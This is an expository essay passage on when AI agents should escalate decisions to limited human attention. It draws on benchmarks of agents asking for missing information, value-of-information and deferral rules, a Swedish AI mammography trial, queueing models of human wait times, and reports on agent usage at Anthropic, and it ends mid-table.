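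Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a test around this kind of knowledge. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without defining how quick a stop has to be. Another asks about countries in the Middle East, and users would disagree about which countries those are. In others, two instructions contradict each other. Trinh and colleagues kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or by a lucky guess.

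The models completed 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, and almost none when they had neither the information nor any way to ask for it. The models date from early 2026, but a better model would have the same problem, because skill at writing database queries doesn't reveal what somebody means by "quick". These tasks call for integration, because the person knows the cutoff but may not know how to write the query. Trinh and colleagues created these gaps on purpose, so the test doesn't show how common they are in ordinary work. When the models could ask a simulated human but had to judge for themselves when to do so, they still completed only 4% to 24% of tasks (see "Noticing that a case is an exception").

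The missing facts in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the ones a manager carries in her head. Its 43 tasks involve planning, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and the organization's records, and an operator holds a few facts that the records lack, such as that one vehicle has to be back at the depot by 10:00 today. Four leading models produced a first plan that could not be carried out on 5% to 28% of tasks when they were given every fact at the start, and on 58% to 98% when they had to get the facts by asking. The best model's average loss rose from 0.03 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a useless one.

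Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions with a single model. The model's first plan was unworkable in 33% of these sessions. People could reject a plan and have the model revise it up to twice, which fixed most of the failures and left 8% of plans unworkable. But when the model had produced a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A person may have the missing knowledge and fail to pass it on, so people fix fewer failures in practice than their knowledge would allow.

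Telling an agent everything at the start can take a lot of work, because people don't know in advance which facts will matter. Garicano uses "packaging cost" for the cost of turning a messy need into a clear task, with the right data and a way to check the result. Agents often can't identify the facts that matter in advance either. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask from the task description alone. It often takes less work to let an agent start and ask for what turns out to be missing.

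#### Can AI pick up this knowledge too?

An AI that reads the company's email and listens to its meetings would learn a great deal of what now seems to be local knowledge. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Mounk objects that an AI that heard every family conversation at home could remember who has to go to the dentist and whether the ballet dress is clean. Garicano replies that much of what people know about each other never becomes information of that kind. A contractor knows which electrician played tricks on him last time and what might get the man to turn up. Employees also have a reason to keep such things to themselves, because what they know gives them power.

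Mounk seems right about anything that people say aloud or write down. If a warehouse closes early on Fridays, a well-connected agent should need to ask at most once. Garicano's point about power is harder to answer, because a more capable model doesn't give a buyer any more reason to reveal how she gets favors from a supplier.

Preferences are different again, because some don't exist until somebody asks about them. An agent can learn many of the manager's preferences from her past choices, and after a thousand purchases it may predict those choices very well. But she may never have thought about whether she would wait two extra weeks to save $3,000 on a turbine, in which case the agent can't find her preference in the records. Garicano gives a medical example in *A New Year's letter to a young person*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent. AI may put the probability that a scan shows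 a tumor at 94%, but the choice between surgery, radiation and waiting depends on trade-offs that the algorithm can't always weigh. Even an AI that was more certain about the tumor would have to ask how much the patient dreads an operation.

### The autonomy threshold

Such knowledge matters much more often in some kinds of work than in others. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarized, Garicano defined the autonomy threshold as the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone and replace the human. Cruise control is below it and a self-driving car is above it. The threshold is higher for messier work, where many tasks depend on one another and on people's relationships. In examples from Garicano that Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy*, AI is already crossing the threshold for writing a single function in a well-specified program, but is still below it for most of the work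 of a nurse or a store manager.

Being good at the central task is not enough to make an AI system autonomous. By 2017, AI systems were beating radiologists on some tests of reading scans, but in 2025 Garicano still described such systems as non-autonomous, because real cases vary and somebody has to be liable. Law and custom also matter. Silicon Continent gives the example of Europe's notaries, whom the law requires even though there is no technical need for them. Garicano also argues that AI cannot hold authority in an organization (see "Different aims and decisions reserved for humans").

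Garicano told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that he expects a "discrete jump" when AI becomes autonomous. In Ide and Talamàs' model, by contrast, the value of human help declines smoothly. The difference comes from whether the human has to check all of the AI's work or only handle the cases it can't. Suppose a lawyer needs 12 minutes to check an AI-drafted contract. If she must check every one, 1,000 contracts take her 200 hours whether the AI gets 90% or 99% right, and her time drops to zero only when she can stop checking. If she sees only the ones the AI couldn't handle, and each still takes 12 minutes, the same 1,000 contracts take her 20 hours at 90% and 2 hours at 99%.

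Management by exception therefore replaces one big jump with many smaller steps, but only if the AI can identify which contracts it got wrong. Otherwise she has to keep checking the contracts it doesn't flag (see "Noticing that a case is an exception").

Escalation also depends on handoffs that take little of the human's time. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own specialized AI for two years. The firm still needs human agents to recognize what customers aren't saying outright and to avoid exchanges that end up on social media. It could in principle have AI handle the routine parts of each conversation and a person handle the delicate ones. But a call about a bug can turn into a much worse problem with the customer's account, and a senior manager said that the constant switching would cost too much. Similarly, in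 the purchasing example, if an escalation takes more than 56% of the time of a fresh case, the human might as well handle the whole thing from the beginning.

### Which questions should still go up

An agent that escalates whenever its confidence falls below a threshold ignores whether the human can resolve its doubt. Suppose it is 60% sure which customs heading applies to a solvent, and also 60% sure that the manager would accept delivery in seven weeks. The manager can settle the delivery question in a few seconds, but she knows less than the agent about the customs heading, and her guess would only make a doubtful answer look approved. The agent should take the customs question to a customs specialist or a stronger model, if there is one. If nobody can answer it, the agent may have to tell the manager that the order carries a risk, which she can weigh even though she can't remove it.

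As agents improve, they should therefore ask a generalist manager fewer technical questions. They should ask fewer questions about her preferences only as they learn from her answers, and they may ask more if they take on longer jobs that involve more choices. If her agents stopped asking about freight rates, she would have no cause for concern, but it would be more worrying if they also stopped asking what she wanted, unless she had given them some way to know.

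Many decisions require both kinds of knowledge, and the agent can often separate them before it asks. If it asks "Which supplier should we use?", the manager has to study the quotes, including technical details that the agent understands better. She can answer much faster, using only what she alone knows, if it asks instead, "The cheaper supplier would save $3,000 but deliver two weeks later. Is that acceptable?" This works only if the agent has worked out the price and the delay correctly, but she would have had trouble checking those anyway.

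A fact that only the human knows may still not be worth asking for. In one task from Tang and colleagues, the agent has to choose the most profitable blend of candy ingredients, and the operator knows today's prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by asking for it. The price of maltose does change the best blend. The models had trouble telling these two kinds of facts apart, uncovering 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

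## Deciding whether one case is worth a human's time

Garicano's model treats all problems as equally valuable, but a mistake in buying a turbine usually costs more than a mistake in buying printer paper. A purchasing agent has to consider that difference, and whether either mistake matters more than what the manager could otherwise do with those few minutes.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose for now that asking is free. The agent is buying a turbine, and the cheaper supplier would save $3,000 but deliver two weeks later. The agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the factory needs the turbine at once, in which case the delay would cost $10,000; otherwise it would cost nothing. The expected cost of the delay is therefore $4,000, so an agent that couldn't ask would pay the extra $3,000 for the faster supplier. If the manager tells the agent whether the factory needs the turbine at once,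 it expects to pay the extra $3,000 only 40% of the time, or $1,200 on average, so her answer is worth $1,800.

If the delay could never cost more than $2,000, the agent would choose the cheaper supplier whatever she said, so her answer would be worth nothing. Tang and colleagues valued the hidden facts in their planning tasks in a similar way. They used software to calculate how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stayed unknown, so nobody had to judge which questions were worth asking.

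Her answer can't be worth less than nothing, at least on average and to an ideal reasoner. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the idea back to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. An agent that doesn't ask has to choose one action to cover every answer she might have given. An agent that asks can choose the best action for each answer. It could still choose the same action every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. With a for actions, s for states of the world and e for possible answers, Good's theorem is

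Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) U(a, s)

The left side is the expected utility of asking first, and the right side is that of acting immediately. They are equal only if the same action is best whatever the answer.

The proof assumes that asking doesn't change the facts that matter. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A buyer who asks a supplier whether he can deliver by Friday has a similar problem, because she reveals that she is in a hurry. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several exceptions, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that information can be harmful because of how other people respond to it. The proof also assumes that the reasoner interprets the answer correctly and knows it will act sensibly on what it learns, and AI agents don't always meet either condition.

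*Don't Look Now* describes a stranger exception, in which an observer glances at a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. The glance rules out everything except the true position and its two neighbors, but the observer can't tell which three positions are left. If the hand is on an odd number, two of the three are even, so the observer becomes 67% confident that the number is even. If it is on an even number, the observer becomes 67% confident that it is odd. If tickets on odd and even are for sale at 60 cents and the winning ticket pays $1, the observer will buy the losing ticket every time and would do better not to look.

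Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this, but Ahmed and Salow's advice is useful either way. They recommend making your action depend on the answer to a question, and looking only as a way to do that. An agent can apply this before it asks anything. If it can't name two answers that would lead it to different actions, it has no reason to ask.

### When asking has a cost

By "free", Ahmed and Salow mean that looking costs no money, time or opportunity. A busy manager's answer is never free in that sense, so the agent has to compare what it gains with what she gives up. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the share of its errors that she would correct. If it acts alone it expects to lose pL, and if it escalates it expects to lose (1 − r)pL. It should escalate if the difference exceeds the cost:

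rpL > wm + d + k

Here m is the number of minutes she needs, w is the price of a minute of her time, d is the cost of delaying the case and k is the cost of interrupting her. If she can't fix the kind of error the agent makes, r is zero and no loss is large enough to justify asking her.

The left side assumes that she never spoils a case the agent had right. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because an agent that has handed over a decision can't ignore a bad answer. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases, and she corrects 90% of those errors but spoils 5% of the cases that were right. In every hundred cases, she fixes 4.5 and spoils 4.75. When an agent is nearly always right, asking for one fact is often safer than handing over the decision.

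For a single fact, the value of the information replaces rpL. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models calculate this value before each question. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then drafts a few multiple-choice or yes/no questions, simulates the answers, estimates how much each question would improve its final choice, and subtracts a fixed penalty per question. The model asks the best question if its value is still positive, and otherwise acts without asking.

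Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight bookings and online shopping. They made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, a confidence threshold, needed retuning for each task and each penalty for asking.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, adapted the method to customer service and got a less encouraging result. They tested eight models on simulated customers and counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Agents using the adapted method took up slightly more attention than agents that could ask freely (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale), and their task scores were two points lower. But this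 version weighed the burden of a question against how much the agent would learn about the customer, and an agent can learn a lot about a customer without making a better decision.

A plain cap of one to three questions worked better. On average, it cut the demand on the customer's attention from 29.5 to 13.7 points, while the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7. Based on these averages, the cap is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about 0.3 points of task score to save one point of attention.

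### Where the price of human time comes from

We should value a manager's minute by the best other thing she could do with it, not by her salary. On a busy day, that is often handling another escalation. If the number of minutes is fixed, we can work out their value from the cases themselves.

Suppose an agent places 100 orders a day, of three types, and the manager corrects 90% of the errors in the orders she checks:

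| Orders | Number | Chance of error | Loss per error | Minutes per check | Gain per check | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine parts (A) | 10 | 30% | $1,000 | 10 | $270 | $27 |
| Office supplies (B) | 30 | 40% | $50 | 2 | $18 | $9 |
| Chemicals (C) | 60 | 5% | $400 | 3 | $18 | $6 |

The reviewer would need 340 minutes to check every order, but she has 60. If the agent escalates the orders it is least sure about, the 30 orders for office supplies fill her hour and she saves $540. If it instead escalates the orders with the highest gain per minute of her time, she checks six orders for machine parts and saves $1,620.

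Ranking by gain per minute is the best policy if she can divide her time finely enough. If she moved a minute from machine parts to office supplies, she would lose $27 and gain $9. If she can only check whole orders, she may have a few minutes left over. In 65 minutes she could check the same six orders for machine parts and use four of the remaining minutes on two orders for office supplies.

The price of her time is what one more minute would save. With a budget of 60 minutes, the next minute would go to machine parts, so the price is $27. It falls as the budget grows:

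| Minutes available | Saved, least certain first | Saved, highest gain per minute first | Price of the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $540 | $1,620 | $27 |
| 120 | $2,160 | $2,880 | $9 |
| 250 | $3,780 | $3,780 | $6 |
| 340 | $4,320 | $4,320 | $0 |

If the agent knows the price per minute of the manager's time, it can judge each order without comparing it with the others. It escalates an order if the gain exceeds that price multiplied by the minutes the manager would spend on it. The company sets the price so that the escalated orders just fill the manager's time. Many agents that share a manager can use the same price without knowing about one another's work.

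With 250 minutes or more, both rankings save the same amount, because both leave chemicals until last. A company with plenty of human time can therefore rank its escalations badly and not notice until that time becomes scarce, for example when it doubles the number of agents per manager.

The company can tell whether it has the right amount of her time by comparing the price with what her time costs. If a minute of her time costs $1.50, even checking chemical orders returns four times its cost, and the company should find somebody to do more checking. But if she could instead negotiate discounts worth $8 a minute, the price would never fall below $8, and the agent should not send her chemical orders even on a quiet afternoon.

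#### The cost of interrupting

Interrupting the manager has a cost beyond the minutes she spends answering. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) calculates the expected cost of an interruption by averaging over the things the person might be attending to. Suppose an interruption costs $5 when the manager is between tasks and $40 when she is negotiating, and the agent thinks there is a 25% chance she is negotiating. The expected cost is $13.75. A check on office supplies gains $18 and takes two minutes. Even at $6 a minute, her time costs $12, which leaves only $6. That is less than the expected cost of the interruption, so the agent shouldn't interrupt her. A check on machine parts would still leave about $196.

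Each interruption disrupts her work by the same amount, however quickly she could answer, so small questions are the first to stop being worth asking. If the orders can wait, the agent could save up several small questions and ask them together (see "Waiting for a busy human").

### Why a fixed confidence threshold is crude

We can find the right threshold for any order by rearranging the rule, so that the agent escalates if

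p > (wm + d + k) / (rL)

The right side depends on the loss, the minutes, the manager's skill and the price of her time. If delay and interruption cost nothing, the chance of error that justifies escalating an order in the example is as follows:

| Orders | At $27 a minute | At $9 a minute | At $6 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine parts | 30% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Office supplies | never | 40% | 26.7% |
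| Chemicals | 22.5% | 7.5% | 5% |

At $27 a minute, the human's two-minute review would cost $54. A wrong order for office supplies costs $50, so the agent shouldn't escalate one even if it is certain that the order is wrong.

No single confidence threshold works here, because the agent is 70% sure of its orders for machine parts and 60% sure of its orders for office supplies, so any threshold that sends the machine parts orders to a human also sends the office supplies orders. A company could do much better by setting a separate threshold for each type of order and raising or lowering them all with the number of staff on duty. Rough estimates of the losses would be enough, since the gains per minute in this example are far apart.

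Better estimates of the losses won't help much if the agent misjudges its chance of error, because the rule multiplies the two. An agent that puts its chance of error at 3% when it is really 30% will undervalue every check by a factor of ten (see "Noticing that a case is an exception").

### Actions that nobody can undo

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of when an agent may need human review. Irreversibility matters partly because it raises the loss from an error. Suppose a wrong order would waste $10,000, but the company can cancel within a week for $200, and there is an 80% chance somebody will notice in time. The expected loss per error is 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,160. If the supplier doesn't allow cancellations, the loss is the full $10,000, and a check before ordering is worth about 4.6 times as much.

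An irreversible action also prevents the agent from using what it learns later to change its decision. In the turbine example, knowing whether the factory was in a hurry was worth $1,800. Suppose the factory will publish its schedule on Friday, which will answer that question for free. If the agent can cancel at no charge, it can order today and change its mind on Friday, but if the order is final, ordering today gives up the $1,800. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and the agent should count it as a cost of acting now.

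Waiting can be irreversible too. If the cheaper supplier's quote expires on Thursday, an agent that waits for the schedule loses the chance to save $3,000. Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by buying a right to cancel from the supplier for, say, $100. That may be less than ten minutes of the manager's time is worth, and it also protects against surprises that neither she nor the agent could have foreseen.

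A rule that sends every irreversible action to a human includes some that matter little, such as sending an email or opening a box of paper clips. A spending limit accounts for the size of an order but not the chance of error. For example, the $45,000 order from a verified supplier needed a manager's approval. If one such order in 1,000 goes wrong and loses the whole sum, and the manager catches 90% of the bad ones, her review saves an average of $40.50 per order. Her time costs $9 a minute, so she should spend at most four and a half minutes on each.

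There are still good reasons for such limits. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million should give that chance more weight. A limit also works when the agent's estimates are badly wrong, or when its aims differ from the company's (see "Different aims and decisions reserved for humans").

### From the reject option to learning to defer

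In computer science, C. K. Chow reached a version of the same rule in papers from 1957 and 1970 on when a machine that reads characters should refuse to classify one. If all errors cost the same and all refusals cost the same, the machine should refuse when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error. This is the rule above when the loss from an error and the price of consulting a human are constant, and the human is always right. A fixed confidence threshold is correct under these assumptions, but they fit a purchasing agent much less well than a machine sorting thousands of similar characters.

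Chow's machine decides which characters to reject without using any information about who will handle them. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which training accounts for a particular human's strengths and weaknesses so that the model can specialize in the cases that the human finds hard. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "defer" as one more answer that the model could give. They proved that, with enough data, their training method leads to the best rule, which is to defer when the human is more likely to be right than the model.

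According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this work pairs one model with one human and learns the rule for deferring in advance from labeled examples. The rule may include a fixed penalty for each deferral, but that doesn't stop the model from deferring 300 cases to someone who has time for 50. Newer methods account for limited capacity directly. A 2024 method assigns cases to several experts, each with a maximum workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum for the human's share of the cases, and lets the human's accuracy vary with the amount of work already done. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deferred cases join a queue, so the penalty for deferring depends on how many cases are already waiting.

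With these limits, the methods resemble the manager with 60 minutes, but she knew all the error rates. Real systems have to learn them, and experts' time is expensive during training too. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces that expense by training on fewer expert answers. After training, experts come on and off shift and get better or worse at the work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for both changes, in a setting where the system gets feedback only on whether the model or expert it chose was right.

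Such partial feedback is a problem for an agent that escalates only when it expects a large gain. Suppose a new regulation raises the error rate on chemical orders from 5% to 20%. Checking them would now gain $24 a minute instead of $6, but if the manager never sees chemical orders, it may be months before anyone finds out. She should therefore check a few orders that look safe, even though each check seems to waste her time.

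Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a limited number of human checks among tasks when nobody knows in advance where the AI is unreliable. Their method learns this from earlier checks. It matched the accuracy of dividing the checks evenly with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another, so the benefit of careful allocation can be small.

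The benefit of choosing which cases humans review also depends on the price of their time. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cheapest way to establish, for example, whether an AI coding assistant is reliable enough, using AI judges and more expensive human ones. Their method relied almost entirely on humans when human review was cheap and almost entirely on AI when it was very expensive. At prices in between, choosing which AI judgments a human should verify cut the total cost by up to 36% compared with using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper.

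### One reader or two

A breast screening site in Hungary applied these ideas to real patients, using an AI system to flag mammograms for an extra review after the usual two radiologists had read them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* reports that the system flagged 10.6% and 11.2% of cases in two pilots. The pilot threshold would have sent staff more cases than they had time to review, so the site changed it before regular use began, and the share fell to 7.4%. Because staff time was limited, fewer cases were worth an extra review. Across all three phases, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%.

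A much larger trial in Sweden, MASAI, randomly assigned women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI system gave 7.2% of the mammograms a score of 10.

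The AI also helped the radiologists read the mammograms. They could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were instructed to turn on these marks only after reading the images themselves. For the roughly 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were instructed to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. They still called back only 38.9% of those women.

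Between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites. Hernström and colleagues published the results on cancers found and workload, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed in January 2026 with the final results on the cancers that screening had missed:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
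| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Because cutting the number of readings might have let more cancers through, the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval for the difference that runs from 0.28 more per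 1,000 women to 0.70 fewer. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening misses no more cancers than two radiologists do, within the 20% margin the researchers had set, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported screening misses fewer.

The AI system allocated second readings well using only a risk threshold. A second radiologist helps mainly when a woman has a cancer that the first radiologist missed. Missing a cancer is serious in any woman, and mammograms all take roughly the same time to read. The stakes and the reading time vary far less than they do between turbines and printer paper, so ranking by risk comes close to ranking by gain per minute. But the researchers counted readings rather than minutes, so we can't tell from the trial exactly how much time the radiologists saved.

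The trial also didn't test the AI's two jobs separately. Removing a second reader is unlikely to uncover more cancers, so the extra 76 probably came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. A hospital that used the AI only to decide which mammograms get a second reader might save as much work but find no more cancers than before. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial tested when one human reader is enough, which is an easier question than when none is needed.

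All the women lived in one part of Sweden, and the trial used one company's AI and one company's mammography machines. Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have caused harm. Of these, 23 had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, although none of the increase was in the lowest-grade form, which is the most likely to be harmless. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The value of a second reading depends on how much a missed cancer harms the woman, which the trial did not measure.

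## Waiting for a busy human

Suppose each of a procurement manager's agents works by itself for 95 minutes and then needs five minutes of her time. She can support 20 of them by Garicano's formula, because 20 five-minute answers fill 100 minutes. That works if the agents take turns. If their questions come at random, she will sometimes be idle and sometimes have four questions at once. She can't use the idle time to answer later questions in advance. Because the agents need all of her time, she never makes up the lost minutes, and the queue keeps growing.

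Researchers who studied how many robots one person can control ran into the same problem. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and others called this number the fan-out and estimated it as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can do useful work without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. For the manager's agents, the fan-out is 95/5 + 1, which is 20 again. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later showed that fan-out estimates for drones fall considerably once they include the time each drone spends waiting for its operator.

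### How waits grow as the day fills up

Queueing theorists call their simplest model of this situation M/M/1. Questions arrive at random, one person answers them in order, and the time per answer varies randomly around its average. The load ρ is the share of her time that the questions take up. A new question finds L others ahead of it on average, including the one she is working on. Each takes five minutes, so the mean wait W is 5L. (In this model even a half-finished answer has five minutes left on average.) Questions arrive at a rate of ρ/5 per minute and each stays for W + 5 minutes, so L also equals ρ(W + 5)/5. Combining the two gives

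W = 5ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Agents | Load | Mean wait | Waiting that one more question adds for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 45 minutes | 450 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 95 minutes | 1,900 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

If the manager has ten agents and adds six, the wait grows by 15 minutes. Going from 18 to 19 adds 50 minutes.

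The last column shows why an agent shouldn't consider only its own wait. At 90% load, an agent that asks one more question waits 45 minutes for the answer. The five minutes it uses also delay every later question until the queue next clears, adding an average of 450 minutes to other agents' combined wait. The price of human time has to cover this delay (see "Deciding whether one case is worth a human's time"). In the earlier example, the company set the price so that escalations just filled the manager's time. If questions arrive at random, it should set a higher price to leave some of her time free. A long queue may also lead her to rush her answers (see "How well people judge when they see only the exceptions").

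The table assumes that questions keep coming at the same rate however long the queue gets, as they do if each waiting agent starts another job. If agents instead stop until they get an answer, a long queue leaves fewer of them working and asking questions, which limits the queue's growth. Going from 20 such agents to 40 raises the mean wait from about 15 minutes to about 100, but raises output by only 15%, because the manager was already busy 87% of the time with 20. The only problem a company in this position may notice is that its agents are often idle.

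The wait also depends on how much the questions vary in length. Suppose nine questions out of ten take the manager one minute and the tenth is a handover that takes 41 minutes. The average is still five minutes, but at 80% load the mean wait rises from 20 minutes to 68, because quick questions get stuck behind handovers. If she always answers the waiting quick questions before starting a handover, quick questions wait about 16 minutes and handovers about 79.

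### Extra layers and shared queues

A knowledge hierarchy saves expert time by sending cases up one layer at a time, but each layer can have its own queue. Alan Beggs's *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) analyzes this trade-off by working out the best hierarchy when workers differ in the range of tasks they can perform. Unskilled workers can handle most tasks at low cost, but a task that passes through several layers may take longer to reach someone who can do it.

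Suppose agents escalate to a junior buyer, who passes the hardest cases to a customs specialist. Both are busy 80% of the time and take five minutes per case. Including waiting time, a case that needs the specialist spends 25 minutes with the junior buyer and another 25 with the specialist. An agent that recognizes such a case should send it straight to the specialist, which would also shorten the junior buyer's queue. The workers in Garicano's model can't do this because they don't know who has the answer, but an agent can often tell that a question is about customs. When agents can't tell, expensive delays give the company more reason to remove the middle layer.

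A company can also shorten waits by having people share a queue. If two managers have separate queues and are each busy 80% of the time, questions wait 20 minutes on average. If both take questions from a single queue, the average wait falls to about nine minutes, because neither is ever idle while the other has a backlog. This suits questions about customs or company policy, but it doesn't help when an agent needs to know what a particular manager wants.

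### Requests for attention at Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company that makes the Claude models, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input.

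That figure doesn't show how long agents queued for answers, because an agent is also waiting for input when it has finished its job and needs a new instruction, or when its user has gone to lunch. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If computing power is cheap, an idle agent costs little, and the company should care more about how late the work gets done.

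Employees couldn't have read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein reports that reading a week's output at 250 words a minute would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

The agents also gave employees little help in deciding what to deal with first. One engineer complained that agents' messages sound equally urgent whether the problem is minor or serious. Hochstein connects this to a list of challenges that Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues drew up more than 20 years ago. They argued that to work well with people, an automated system needs some model of what those people are doing and intend to do. Without one, an agent can't tell when it's a good time to interrupt.

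Employees responded by doing more "meta-work", such as writing specifications for groups of agents, having one agent review another's output, and building an agent to triage the others' requests. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. These figures are approximate because an automatic classifier estimated them from 2,000 one-line descriptions of chats, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Anthropic is also unusual because its staff are under pressure to use its own product for everything.

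A triage agent needs to know what each hour of delay costs and how long each answer will take. If nothing new is coming in, the manager minimizes the total cost of delay by ranking questions by delay cost divided by answering time and answering the highest first. This is known as Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper by Wayne Smith. Suppose a question about a turbine costs $60 for every hour it waits and takes ten minutes to answer, while one about printer paper costs $10 an hour and takes one minute. She should answer the paper question first, because the turbine question then waits only one more minute. The rule assumes that every question needs her, so a different order may be better if some agents might find the answer themselves.

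### When to keep searching

Wang and colleagues divide time into periods. In each period, an agent can either search once for its missing fact or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on that fact. The agents share one human, who is available in any period with probability a and can then answer one question. After asking, an agent can keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the fact before she answers.

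Each period in which a job is unfinished costs w, and each search costs c. Sending a question costs κ because it interrupts the human, and answering it costs η because it takes her time. The fact is in the records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

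This falls with every failed search.

Suppose an agent has no other work and has already asked, but the human is away. It should search again if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the human's answering time, η, plus w for each period of waiting, which lasts 1/a periods on average. For example, let w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A successful search then saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

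| Failed searches so far | Chance the next succeeds | Expected saving | Cost of a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The agent should therefore keep searching until it has failed five times, and then simply wait.

The AI should search longer before asking when the penalty for interrupting, κ, is larger. With these numbers, it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three if κ is 8. If κ is 60, it should ask only after six failures, one more than it would tolerate after asking, because a success before asking also avoids the interruption penalty.

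### Asking sooner when there is other work

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to have less reason to bother the human. Wang and colleagues show that it can have more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fact is in the records and one search is enough to find out. The human is available half the time. A search costs 0.1, while a period of delay, an interruption and an answer cost 1 each. The total expected costs are then:

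| Situation | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
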